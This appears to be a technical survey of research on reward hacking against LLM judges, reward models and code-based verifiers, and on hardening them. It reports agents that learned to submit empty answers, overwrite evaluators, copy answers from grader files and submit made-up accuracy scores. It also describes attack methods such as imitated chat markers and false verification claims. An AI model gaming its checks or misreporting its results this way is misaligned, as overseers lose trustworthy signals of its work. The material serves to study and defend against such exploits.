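Zhao and colleagues tested ten existing judges on about 18,000 questions from five datasets. Each judge saw the question, the reference answer and one of ten responses that contained no answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. The table shows eight of the judges.

| Judge | Average false acceptance | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
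| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The averages are rates per attempt. An attacker who tried all ten responses on each question would do at least as well as with the best one alone. Against GPT-4o, the attacker would succeed on at least 53.6% of the school mathematics problems.

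The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty responses on a dataset covering many subjects but 28.2% on competition mathematics. GPT-4o accepted 3.6% on competition mathematics and 21.5% on school mathematics. A builder therefore can't assume that a judge that rejects these responses in one subject will reject them in another.

The researchers discovered the problem when a training run went wrong. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and the smaller model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). They then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with the same two-word heading and nearly all the rest with a single sentence announcing a solution. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

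### An upper bound on success

Li and colleagues looked for text that an agent might plausibly write during training. Their program started from 50 questions in each dataset and used the judge's next-word predictions to propose strings of one to seven tokens. It kept the strings that changed a rejection into an acceptance.

The program attacked six general-purpose judges on four datasets. It succeeded on more than 90% of tasks in 22 of the 24 judge-dataset pairs. These success rates are upper bounds because each string replaced the entire response, and the attack counted as successful on a task if any string in the pool worked. One pool held 936 strings. The median success rate for a single string was 30.3%.

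Li and colleagues also tried the ten responses from Zhao and colleagues' study, again counting the attack as successful on a task if any of the ten worked. The average success rate was between 54% and 72% on three datasets and 97% on the fourth. The new method did better on those three, but some of its advantage may come from making many more attempts.

Success was much lower when the same strings followed a wrong solution instead of replacing it. The average success rate was 58.1% against Omni-Judge, 27.5% against Llama-3.2-3B and at most 23% against the Qwen and Gemma judges. The rates probably fell because the judges now had a wrong answer to reject.

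However, an agent in training can leave out its solution. Li and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. In five of ten runs on competition problems and three of ten on school mathematics, the judge falsely accepted at least 200 of about 8,000 outputs. Across these runs, 88% of the false acceptances were for completely empty outputs, so the agent mostly found a simpler exploit than the search had.

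These results also show why one clean training run is weak evidence that a judge resists exploitation. If an exploit takes over in 30% of runs, three runs will all look clean about a third of the time. A stronger agent, with 7 billion parameters, exploited the judge less but did not stop. Its three runs had between 96 and 191 false acceptances each.

### When one test misses a weakness

The strings from Li and colleagues' search fooled General-Verifier, a model trained to compare answers with a reference, on less than 4% of tasks in every dataset. But when the researchers used it as the judge in training, all five runs collapsed. The verifier made up answers for solutions that stopped before reaching one, then accepted them.

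The studies also disagree about this verifier. Zhao and colleagues found a response that fooled it 87% of the time on competition mathematics, while Li and colleagues report almost no success with the same set of ten responses. Neither paper explains the difference. One possible cause is that General-Verifier normally reasons before giving its verdict, whereas the method in *AdvJudge-Zero* reads the verdict from the first token. Whatever the cause, a change in how the system reads the verdict is a reason to test the verifier again, as is a new prompt.

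Omni-Judge had a weakness that a search of its own predictions missed. Excluding strings that contained the reference answer, the search found only 35 that worked, each on a single question. Yet strings found by attacking other models fooled Omni-Judge on more than 96% of tasks in three of the four datasets. Many of these strings imitated the hidden markers that separate speakers in a chat. The builder should therefore test with text from several sources, including other models.

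### A gradient attack that failed

Tiwari and colleagues attacked three process reward models with text optimised using the models' weights. They optimised 100 tokens on eight wrong solutions to competition problems, then added the tokens to eight solutions from the following year's competition.

| Reward model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | 0.305 | 0.924 |
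| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.287 | 0.245 |

On this test, the Qwen model looks the most robust. The researchers then used it to train a small agent, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Within 100 steps, the agent's outputs scored a perfect 1.0, but none were correct. The agent had learned to write one sentence promising to solve the problem, then stop.

The two results are compatible because the attackers could change different things. The Qwen model looks for errors, and the researchers scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The optimised text could not remove the wrong steps, so the lowest score stayed low. The agent could leave out every step and write only sentences that make no mathematical claim, which contain no errors to penalise.

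The gradient search also performed poorly on the eight solutions used for optimisation. The Qwen model's average score was 0.658 without any added text and only 0.437 with the best 100 tokens. Because the search did worse than no attack at all, its failure is very weak evidence that no successful attack exists.

The smallest Skywork model was also vulnerable in training. The reward it gave rose above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. To find out how much of the gain depended on wording, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained agent solve new problems, then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained agent averaged 0.246, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain.

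This is surprising because the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's scores hardly changed when the researchers rephrased ordinary solutions. The difference in size may explain part of the contrast. Training also pushes an agent towards wording that the reward model scores highly. Ordinary solutions may rarely contain that wording, so a test that rephrases them could miss a weakness that an agent would find.

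The study is small, with eight solutions for each stage of the gradient attack and one small agent. The problems were very hard for that agent, so its low accuracy doesn't prove that better rewards would have taught it to solve them. But the verifier gave perfect scores to an empty promise, which is clear evidence of an exploit.

### Judges that reason before deciding

Generative verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while discriminative verifiers give the verdict directly. Huang and colleagues compared the two on about 471 math problems. They replaced the answer to each problem with 13 kinds of attack, including meaningless characters, instructions to the judge and false claims of verification.

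| Verifier | Kind | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Generative | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Generative | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Generative | 12.3% |
| General-Verifier | Generative | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 3.7% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | Discriminative | 0.4% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | Discriminative | 0.1% |

The two xVerify models were clearly the most robust of the ten that the researchers tested. The researchers also report that no reward hacking appeared in a training run where a discriminative verifier supplied the rewards. But the xVerify models are the only discriminative models in the table, and their developers trained them on about 190,000 examples. That training could explain their robustness better than their lack of written reasoning could.

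Zhao and colleagues' results support this doubt. Their general-purpose judges also had to answer yes or no without explanation, and several failed badly. The researchers then asked some of these judges to reason first and took the majority of five verdicts. The average false acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence supports xVerify much more strongly than it supports discriminative verifiers in general.

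Training a model to verify answers can make it easier to fool. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 20,000 of its own responses whose verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's. On ordinary answers that a rule checker had rejected, the model's precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. Its average vulnerability to the attacks also rose, from 12.3% to 18.8%.

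The weakness then appeared in training, when the researchers used the fine-tuned model to review answers that the rule checker had rejected. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply above the reward that GPT-4o would have given. The agent had started to submit single symbols and long runs of random characters. The original model did not show this divergence, so a builder who chose the model with the higher accuracy on ordinary answers would have picked the one that failed.

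### Larger and newer judges

Larger judges are not reliably safer. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest had the lowest false-acceptance rate, but its verdicts on ordinary answers barely agreed with human annotators' (a kappa of 0.10). The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters best combined low false acceptance with agreement with the annotators, and false acceptance rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Llama-3-70B did slightly worse than Llama-3-8B.

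Size seems to help more among small models. In Huang and colleagues' tests, three 7-billion-parameter models each did slightly better than the 1.5-billion-parameter version from the same family. The larger Skywork reward model also resisted the gradient attack much better than the smaller one.

Newer models have a mixed record too. Claude 4 Sonnet, released in May 2025, accepted empty responses twice as often on average as the older o1. Qwen3-30B is newer and larger than Qwen2.5-7B, yet Zhao and colleagues' ten responses fooled it on more tasks in all four datasets that Li and colleagues used. On competition problems from the AIME, the responses fooled Qwen3-30B on 82% of tasks and Qwen2.5-7B on 37%.

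All four studies tested older models, including Llama-3, GPT-4o and the Qwen2.5 family from 2024, and none tested a judge released in 2026. Their percentages are poor estimates for current judges, which could do much better or have different weaknesses. Anthropic's 2026 attack tests on its command classifier don't show how current judges would perform, because that classifier looks for dangerous commands and doesn't grade answers.

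A builder who uses a current judge has to test it directly. The best first test is to submit responses that contain no answer, because trying ten of them on a few hundred tasks takes very little compute and requires no access to the model. The builder should then try the other classes of attack, with some submissions that keep the wrong solution and some that replace it. If the judge will supply training rewards, the builder should also run several short training runs and regularly compare the rewards with an oracle's verdicts. General-Verifier and the Qwen reward model both passed tests that used less compute and then failed this one.

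## Hardening a learned verifier

An attack test produces a list of wrong outputs that the judge accepted. The easiest repair is to have code strip special characters and imitation chat markers from each output before the judge reads it, but whether this helps depends on the judge. Li and colleagues took a pool of attack strings and removed every one that contained a special character, a chat marker, a verdict word or a label from the judge's prompt. The remaining strings fooled Omni-Judge on 1.4% of tasks, compared with 30.4% for the full pool. They still fooled Qwen3-30B on 94.5%, compared with 98.3%. Qwen3-30B has to be retrained, because ordinary words were enough to fool it and a filter can't remove those without damaging correct answers.

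### Training on known failures

Fine-tuning trains the judge further on labelled examples, which can include attacks marked as wrong. Zhao and colleagues produced such examples without running any attacks. They started with 160,000 existing examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict. They had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 of the questions step by step and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task or introduces a method. They labelled these sentences as wrong, added them to the existing examples, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000. They then tested it with their ten responses that contain no answer.

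| Judge | Average false acceptance | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Fine-tuned with the 20,000 truncated solutions as well | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary examples of checking answers, and the truncated solutions helped mainly with the worst cases. Another team trained the second judge, however, so other differences may have contributed. The repair doesn't seem to have made the judge too strict. On 500 ordinary answers, it agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the second judge did (a kappa of 0.90 compared with 0.91). A builder who copies the method should check that the truncated solutions don't already contain the answer, because any that do would teach the judge to reject correct work.

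These results come from fixed test questions and attacks of the kind the repair targeted. Li and colleagues tested the repaired judge more widely. The same ten responses, tried together, fooled it on at most 0.02% of tasks in any dataset. Much larger pools of strings, found by attacking other models, fooled it on 2% to 10% of tasks. None of those strings worked when appended to a wrong solution instead of replacing it.

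### Choosing the failures

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned judges on the attack strings they had found. Each judge received 10,000 examples, half of them correct. The correct ones gave the reference answer in untidy formats, so that the judge would not learn to reject anything unusual. The wrong ones were ordinary wrong answers, attack strings on their own, and attack strings inside plausible solutions. For each judge, the training strings came from models in its own family and the test strings from other families.

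The repair cut the share of tasks on which the test strings fooled Qwen3-30B from 98.3% to 0.4%. Omni-Judge, which is based on a Llama model, learned to reject the training strings but little else. The share for those strings fell from 99% to zero, but the share for the test strings rose slightly, from 30.4% to 32.3%.

This was largely due to the mix of strings. The researchers sorted Omni-Judge's 265 training strings into nine classes by how they were built, and 230 fell into two classes. On one dataset, 99% of the attacks that still worked imitated the label that introduces the reference answer, a type almost absent from the training strings. The researchers then tried other selections from the same pool.

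| Strings used to train Omni-Judge | Tasks on which unseen strings succeed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 265, as found | 32.3% | 0% |
| All 265, with equal weight for each class | 10.0% | 0% |
| 10, covering all nine classes | 4.0% | 0% |
| 10 that had worked on the most questions | 98.2% | 0% |
| 5, each from a different class | 1.3% | 16.5% |
| 50, mostly from two classes | 99.9% | 0% |

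Three of these six repairs left the judge easier to fool. Each of the small selections had only one training run, so the difference between 4% and 10% may not mean much, but the difference between 4% and 98% is hard to attribute to chance. A builder who makes the seemingly obvious choice of training on the ten most effective attacks could make the judge far worse without noticing, because those ten would now fail. The test after a repair therefore has to include classes of attack left out of training.

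### What fine-tuning leaves

Li and colleagues then used the hardened Qwen3-30B to train the very small agent that had exploited the original. On competition problems, the average number of false acceptances per run fell from 655 to 42, out of about 8,000 outputs. A few very bad runs inflate the 655 average, so the number of collapsed runs is a better measure. Across competition and school problems, eight runs reached 200 false acceptances with the original judge, while none of the 20 runs with the hardened judge did.

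The judge also became better at rejecting empty outputs, which its training strings did not cover. Across the 20 runs, it accepted 74 of them, compared with 11,594 before hardening. The agent's true accuracy on competition problems was 19.0% with the hardened judge and 15.4% with the original. In two of the ten runs on those problems, the agent's responses still shrank to fewer than 30 words, which is a sign of trouble.

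New attacks gave a less favourable result for Omni-Judge. When the researchers repeated their search using the hardened judges' own predictions, none of the 50 candidate strings found for Omni-Judge worked, and none of the 807 found for Qwen3-30B did. This is weak evidence that hardening helped Omni-Judge, because searching its predictions had found almost nothing before hardening. The researchers also searched two other models and found 3,954 new strings. These succeeded 12.25% of the time against the Omni-Judge trained with equal weight for each class, and 31% of the time against the one trained on the strings as found.

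Omni-Judge seems to have learned to recognise certain kinds of text, which is why a wider range of kinds helped. If it had learned the general rule that a response without the right answer is wrong, it should have rejected the new strings too. Qwen3-30B generalised much better from the same sort of training, so a repair that works on one judge may not work on another. It is also unclear how much Omni-Judge's remaining weakness would matter in training, because the small agent never found it, even with the original Omni-Judge.

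### Making the attacker part of training

A builder can also train a model to attack the judge, retrain the judge on the successful attacks, and then attack it again. But someone has to confirm that each accepted output is bad, which is difficult when there is no reference answer, as with general advice or essays. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model for this. Their loop has five steps:

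1. Train two reward models, R₁ and R₂, to score responses. R₁ is the target.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write responses that R₁ scores highly and R₂ scores very low.
3. Keep a response only if R₁ scores it above the average for an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt, and the two reward models disagree about it far more than they usually do.
4. Pair each of these with an ordinary response that R₁ scores above average, and label the ordinary one as better.
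5. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data, train a new reward model from scratch, and return to step 2.

For a response y, the attacker's reward is

R₁(y) − λR₂(y), if R₁(y) is above that average

If R₁(y) is not above the average, the attacker gets R₁(y) minus a large penalty. The attacker therefore has to fool the target before it can gain from disagreement between the two models. The weight λ was between 8 and 12. When λ was 1, the attack's success rate on a simulated task fell from 93% to 16%, probably because the attacker could earn reward with good responses that the two models rated differently.

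This loop uses no human labels, so it relies on disagreement being a sign of low quality. In the simulation, where a third reward model supplied the true score, this held only for the attacker's outputs: the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 for those and −0.05 for ordinary responses. Disagreement can therefore help find attacks, but it is a poor reason to lower the score of an ordinary response.

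Human annotators who compared about 50 pairs per model confirmed that the attack succeeded 100%, 83% and 79% of the time against reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. But Bukharin and colleagues tested the repair only on reward models with 8 billion parameters. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked on these models, and an agent could train against them for two to three times as many steps before its quality fell below its starting level. The best quality the agent reached in the simulation improved only slightly. The repair therefore mostly delays reward hacking, which is useful because a builder rarely knows exactly when to stop training.

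The two rounds tripled the compute, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding more than about 1,000 attack pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to each other. The attacker also gets no reward for finding a kind of bad response that both R₁ and R₂ overrate. The attack may therefore stop working after two rounds because it has no disagreements left to exploit, even though R₁ and R₂ still share weaknesses.

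Prover-verifier games, which date from 2021, solve the labelling problem differently. A verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, while a model called the prover learns to convince it. In a 2024 version for language models, one prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover earned reward for wrong solutions that it accepted. Assigning these rewards requires knowing which solutions are wrong, so, as Bukharin and colleagues point out, this version works only where a rule can check the answer, as in school mathematics. A builder with such a rule may not need a learned verifier for those tasks, but could train one on them and test whether it also resists being fooled on tasks without a rule.

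### From opinions to evidence

A hardened judge still bases its verdict on what it reads. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe a system that runs checks on the finished work instead. It uses language models in six separate roles, coordinated by ordinary code. For the login patch, it would work like this:

1. One model lists the claims in the agent's record, such as "the form now refuses an empty password". It does this before any check runs, so the results can't influence the list.
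2. A second model writes the conditions that the finished work must meet. It sees the task and basic information about the original files, but not the agent's account, so the agent can't reduce the goal to "the existing tests pass". It also turns each of the agent's claims into checks.
3. A critic looks for a case in which every check passes but the work is wrong, or in which correct work fails a check. If an objection still stands after the last round, the claim remains unverified.
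4. For each check, one model proposes a procedure, another carries it out, and a third reviews whether the result settles the question. Here, the procedure might start the patched program and try to log in without a password.
5. Code combines the reviewed results into one of five verdicts, from "verified" to "refuted".

Under the code's rules, a check that crashes or times out never counts as support, and the agent's record alone can't establish anything about the final state. A transcript line saying that all tests passed therefore isn't enough. The system saves each piece of evidence so that someone can repeat the check.

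No model can award a pass directly, but models still decide what the task requires, which procedure would test it and whether the result is convincing. If the second model leaves out null passwords and the critic misses the omission, the code can mark a faulty patch as verified. A single language model, GPT-5.6-luna, filled all the roles in the experiments, so the roles may well have shared mistakes.

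Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks with five recorded runs for each. They credited the system with picking a successful run on 80 tasks. A judge that used the same model to compare transcripts got 74, and the best possible score was 86. The comparison probably favours the new system, because a task counted if any run ranked first or tied for first was successful, and five broad verdicts produce ties much more easily than the judge's fine-grained scores do. A verifier that gave all five runs the same verdict would have scored 86. The system would therefore get at most 80 tasks right if it had to submit one run for each.

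The recorded agents also had no chance to adapt to this verifier, so the evaluation doesn't measure its resistance to exploitation. The verifier was scored against the benchmark's tests, but Sun and colleagues report that their system found runs that those tests had wrongly passed. Some of the verifier's apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct rejections.

### Requirements as logic

*FormalJudge* leaves less of the final decision to a model's judgement. It breaks the user's request into small factual questions, finds the answers in the record of the run, and uses a solver to check whether they satisfy the requirements. In one example, the user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800. If the traveller flies, the hotel booking must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March, which is within budget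 but breaks the hotel rule.

Code reads the prices and dates directly from the booking data, and a language model answers only the questions that need interpretation. The system then writes the requirements in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and passes them to the Z3 solver. The total of $750 is within the budget, but check-in is a day before arrival, so the trip fails the check. A judge reading the whole record could easily miss the one-day mismatch.

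As with any formal proof, the verdict is only as reliable as the statement being proved. A language model still decides which requirements the request contains and extracts any facts that code can't read. The solver ignores the agent's explanations, and *FormalJudge* claims immunity to persuasion on that basis. But the model that extracts facts still reads tool results, which may include a web page with instructions aimed at that model.

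With Claude 4.5 Opus as the judge, the method agreed with the reference labels more often than ordinary LLM judges did on all three benchmarks in the study, by 16.6% on average. It also did better than a judge that could write and run Python. Breaking the request into small questions may explain these gains better than the proofs do, because once every fact has a value, as in the Paris example, ordinary code can compare the numbers just as reliably.

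The February 2026 version of the paper takes its reference labels from a majority vote of three frontier models, not from Claude 4.5 Opus alone. This makes the labels less dependent on one model's mistakes, but Claude is still both the judge under test and one of the three voters. Another result avoids that overlap by using a smaller judge. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents with over 90% accuracy. If human labels confirmed that figure, it would be good evidence that a weak model can check a stronger one when each question is simple enough.

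### The price of strictness

All these repairs are meant to reduce false acceptances without adding many false rejections. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove how many false rejections can result from allowing no false acceptances while a verifier is still learning.

Suppose an agent can use eight commands, and exactly one is forbidden, but the verifier doesn't know which. The set of candidate rules, H, contains "reject only command 1", "reject only command 2", and so on, so its size, |H|, is 8. The agent proposes commands one at a time, the verifier accepts or rejects each, and a person then reveals the correct verdict.

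A verifier that must never accept the forbidden command has to reject every command that might be forbidden. It rejects command 1, learns that this command was allowed, rejects command 2, and so on. It can make |H| − 1 = 7 false rejections before it identifies the rule. A verifier that may make one false acceptance can accept every command until it accepts the forbidden one, which identifies the rule.

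With other sets of rules, a verifier may need more than one mistake to find the correct rule. If it is allowed to make both kinds of error, it can always follow the majority of the rules that are still possible. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of those rules were wrong too, and it discards them. It therefore makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, where |H| is the number of rules it starts with. For eight rules, that is three mistakes.

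The difference grows quickly with |H|. Balcan and colleagues give a general limit for a verifier that may make at most k false acceptances. Its total number of mistakes of both kinds is at most the largest m for which

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ |H|

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. For a million candidate rules, this gives:

| False acceptances allowed | Limit on all mistakes |
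|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

Most of the saving comes from allowing the first false acceptance. This is well worth doing during training if the mistake would be harmless, for example because it happens in a sandbox or a person reviews the action before it takes effect.

A strict verifier doesn't always make this many mistakes. Suppose instead that each of 20 commands may be allowed or forbidden independently of the others, which gives 2²⁰ possible rules, again about a million. A strict verifier can start with an empty list of allowed commands and add each command it learns it wrongly rejected. It makes at most 20 mistakes, which is log₂|H|, and never accepts a forbidden command. Balcan and colleagues show the same for a puzzle in which the verifier has to learn which moves are legal. A list of permitted actions is therefore a good design when an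 accepted mistake would be serious, provided the actions are few enough to list.

Retries reduce the harm from false rejections, and they are far more effective when a verifier checks each step. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time. Its chance of getting all 20 right is about one in a million. With a perfect verifier for each step, it can retry each step until it passes, which takes about 40 step attempts in total. Balcan and colleagues extend this to verifiers that make mistakes. The rate of false acceptances sets an upper limit on how often the system delivers a wrong solution, while false rejections mainly make it answer "I don't know" more often.

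Their proofs assume that one rule in H is exactly right and that someone reveals the correct verdict after each mistake. Neither is guaranteed for an LLM judge, so the limits don't predict how many errors a real one will make. A false rejection can also lead an agent to make unusual attempts it would never have made with a perfect verifier. Recordings of runs checked by a perfect verifier don't include those attempts. Balcan and colleagues prove that a verifier trained only on such recordings can accept far more wrong steps than one trained on runs shaped by its own verdicts. A builder should therefore collect new failures from runs in which the current verifier was making the decisions.

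## Finding and repairing exploits in programmatic verifiers

Persuasive text has no effect on a verifier that is ordinary code, but an agent with a command line may be able to edit a results file, replace a program that the tests call, or find the expected answer and copy it. Many of these exploits work through the harness, the software that sets up a task, runs the agent and then runs the verifier.

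### What harnesses allow and what agents do

A team at Berkeley built an agent to find out how many points exploits alone could earn. The agent scored 100% on six of eight agent benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving any tasks, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026). These results show how high a determined attacker can score, but they don't measure how much exploits contributed to any published score.

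Test suites for code patches are harder to audit, because a patch that passes may be correct. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacker, a language model, received the issue, the tests that a fix has to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and tried to write patches that pass without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference fix on the same inputs, and counted a task as hackable only if some passing patch behaved differently. This check removed three of the first attacker's 14 apparent successes, where the only passing patches were copies of the reference fix. An earlier version of the paper lacked the check and reported that 28.6% of tasks were hackable, and Gupta and Joshi still quote 28.5%.

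| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input that the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The right-hand column is the stricter measure, since a patch that differs from the reference only on other inputs may be a valid alternative. The hackability rate for the same 49 tasks therefore ranges from 8% to 58%, depending on the attacker and the definition. A hackability rate means little unless the reader knows which attacker was used and what it could see.

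These attackers were told to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took shortcuts when given ordinary instructions for multi-step tasks, such as searching logs and training small models. As is common practice, grading scripts and other data were in folders that the agent could read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits, o3 used them in 11.8% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%.

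Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding new shortcuts. Honest solutions then took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and to between 1% and 2% for the two Claude models. The increase for either Claude model could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in all 13. Finding no exploits on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't use them on harder ones. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little about current agents from the rates themselves.

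Nobody knows how many passes on current leaderboards are undeserved. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. Another audit, TestJack, used new tests written for each passing run and rejected 43.5% of the DeepSWE passes it examined. The audits covered different models and runs, and Rajan also had a much stricter rule for counting a patch as wrong. The patch had to fail a stated requirement when run, and three model reviews all had to agree, so 0.9% is a lower bound. No person labelled Rajan's cases. A human review of a few hundred disputed patches would probably do more to settle the question than another automated audit.

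### Four recurring faults

The most dangerous fault is running the agent and the verifier on the same machine, because one exploit can then work on many tasks. For example, the agent can replace a tool that the verifier will call later. Zhong and colleagues collected eight published attack strategies for Terminal Bench's command-line tasks, all of which tampered with tools or files that the verifier relied on. When they described these strategies to Gemini 3.1 Pro, about half of its attacks succeeded. The same fault can also ruin training. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a small model could overwrite its own evaluator. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the tasks. Agents do not always find such exploits; in another study, only two of eight did so through reinforcement learning alone.

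Environments also commonly contain answers that the agent can read. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) treats solutions left in the environment and readable tests as the two typical exploits in benchmarks of this kind. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. In one run, o3 found a file used by the grader that already listed the records, and copied them in two tool calls. Its answer was correct, so a verifier that checked only the answer would have passed it.

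A third fault is weak matching, in which the verifier checks for a sign of the work rather than the work itself. One task asked for a script that clones a disk image. The agent's script only gave the existing file a second name, but it passed because the verifier looked for a file with identical contents. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,632 runs in which agents exploited a verifier. In 2,243 of them, the agent's solution passed the tests but contained no real logic.

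Finally, many verifiers rely on files that the agent wrote. Thaman describes a task in which the agent had to train a model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script and found that it never opened the model file, so the agent submitted an empty model file and a report with made-up scores. Running the verifier on a separate machine would not have helped, because the false report would have been copied there too.

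Fairly simple changes to the harness can prevent much of this. Thaman protected the grading files, restricted what the agent could read, checked each step and randomised intermediate results. Exploits fell from 6.5% of cases to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). Protecting the grading process more strictly was the most effective single change, followed by restricting what the agent could read.

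Weak matching takes more work to repair because it differs from task to task. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro had engineers review the benchmark's 731 tasks, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that they repaired or removed 480. Rajan puts the work at 404 engineer-hours, though some of it went into fixing unclear instructions and tests that reject correct work. Claude Sonnet 5.5, with at most two attempts per task, still found exploits on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired set. One of its patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of answers to the 16 queries in the tests.

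### The hacker-fixer loop

A language model can do this work for far less money. Zhong and colleagues introduced a loop in June 2026 in which one model attacks a verifier, another repairs it, and a third checks that the task is still solvable. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, published an improved version in October. It works as follows:

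1. Separate the verifier from the agent. The system runs the reference solution in a disposable copy of the environment, notes which files change, and makes a list of the files that count as the agent's output. From then on, it copies only those files to a clean environment where the verifier runs.
2. Attack. A model called the hacker reads the verifier's source code and gets three attempts to pass without doing the task. If an attempt passes, an LLM judge decides whether it was an exploit or honest work.
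3. Patch. A model called the fixer studies the exploit and changes the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of output files.
4. Review. A model compares the patch with the task's instructions and can reject it.
5. Replay. The patched verifier has to accept every solution in a collection of known good ones.
6. Solve again. A fresh solver, which sees only the original instructions, has to complete the task and pass.
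7. Repeat. If the patch gets through all three gates, the next attack targets the new verifier. If not, the fixer gets the reason for the rejection and tries again.

The loop normally stops when all three attacks in a round fail, and otherwise after 15 rounds.

The review is meant to stop the fixer from changing the task. A fixer could end all attacks on a speed measurement by dropping the speed requirement, and every good solution would still pass. The replay prevents a patch from rejecting solutions that people or models have already found. But a correct solution may differ from all of these, so the loop also needs the fresh solver. In one task, the agent had to write a command-line program that classifies images. The fixer shortened the list of output files sent to the verifier so that attackers couldn't include unwanted ones, and all 11 known solutions still passed. The fresh solver then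 wrote a correct program that needed a file no longer on the list. The program failed without it, and the loop rejected the patch. On its next attempt, the fixer added the file to the list.

Another task, fixing a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, shows why one repair is rarely enough. At first the system copied the whole project folder to the verifier, so the hacker replaced the tests in it. The fixer then allowed only the one source file that needed changing and added new tests. Next, the hacker used that file to disable the function that the new tests used to compare numbers. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, which the hacker's code found and overwrote. Later attacks returned prepared answers for the test cases or ended the test run early. Most of these weaknesses became visible only after an earlier repair had blocked an easier exploit. In a separate test, Claude Opus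 5 failed to beat the final verifier in all three attempts.

### Results on Terminal Bench

Zeng and colleagues tested weak-to-strong hardening, in which a weaker model repairs a verifier that has to withstand stronger agents. They used GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, to harden 102 Terminal Bench tasks, then attacked the hardened tasks with stronger models. This matters because the agents that face a verifier next year may be more capable than any model available to repair it today.

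The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, which made three attempts per task under each condition. An attack counted as successful only if it passed the verifier and an LLM judge confirmed that it was an exploit.

| Share of attempts that passed | Original | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with published strategies | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
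| Attack with the verifier's source | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Legitimate solving | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

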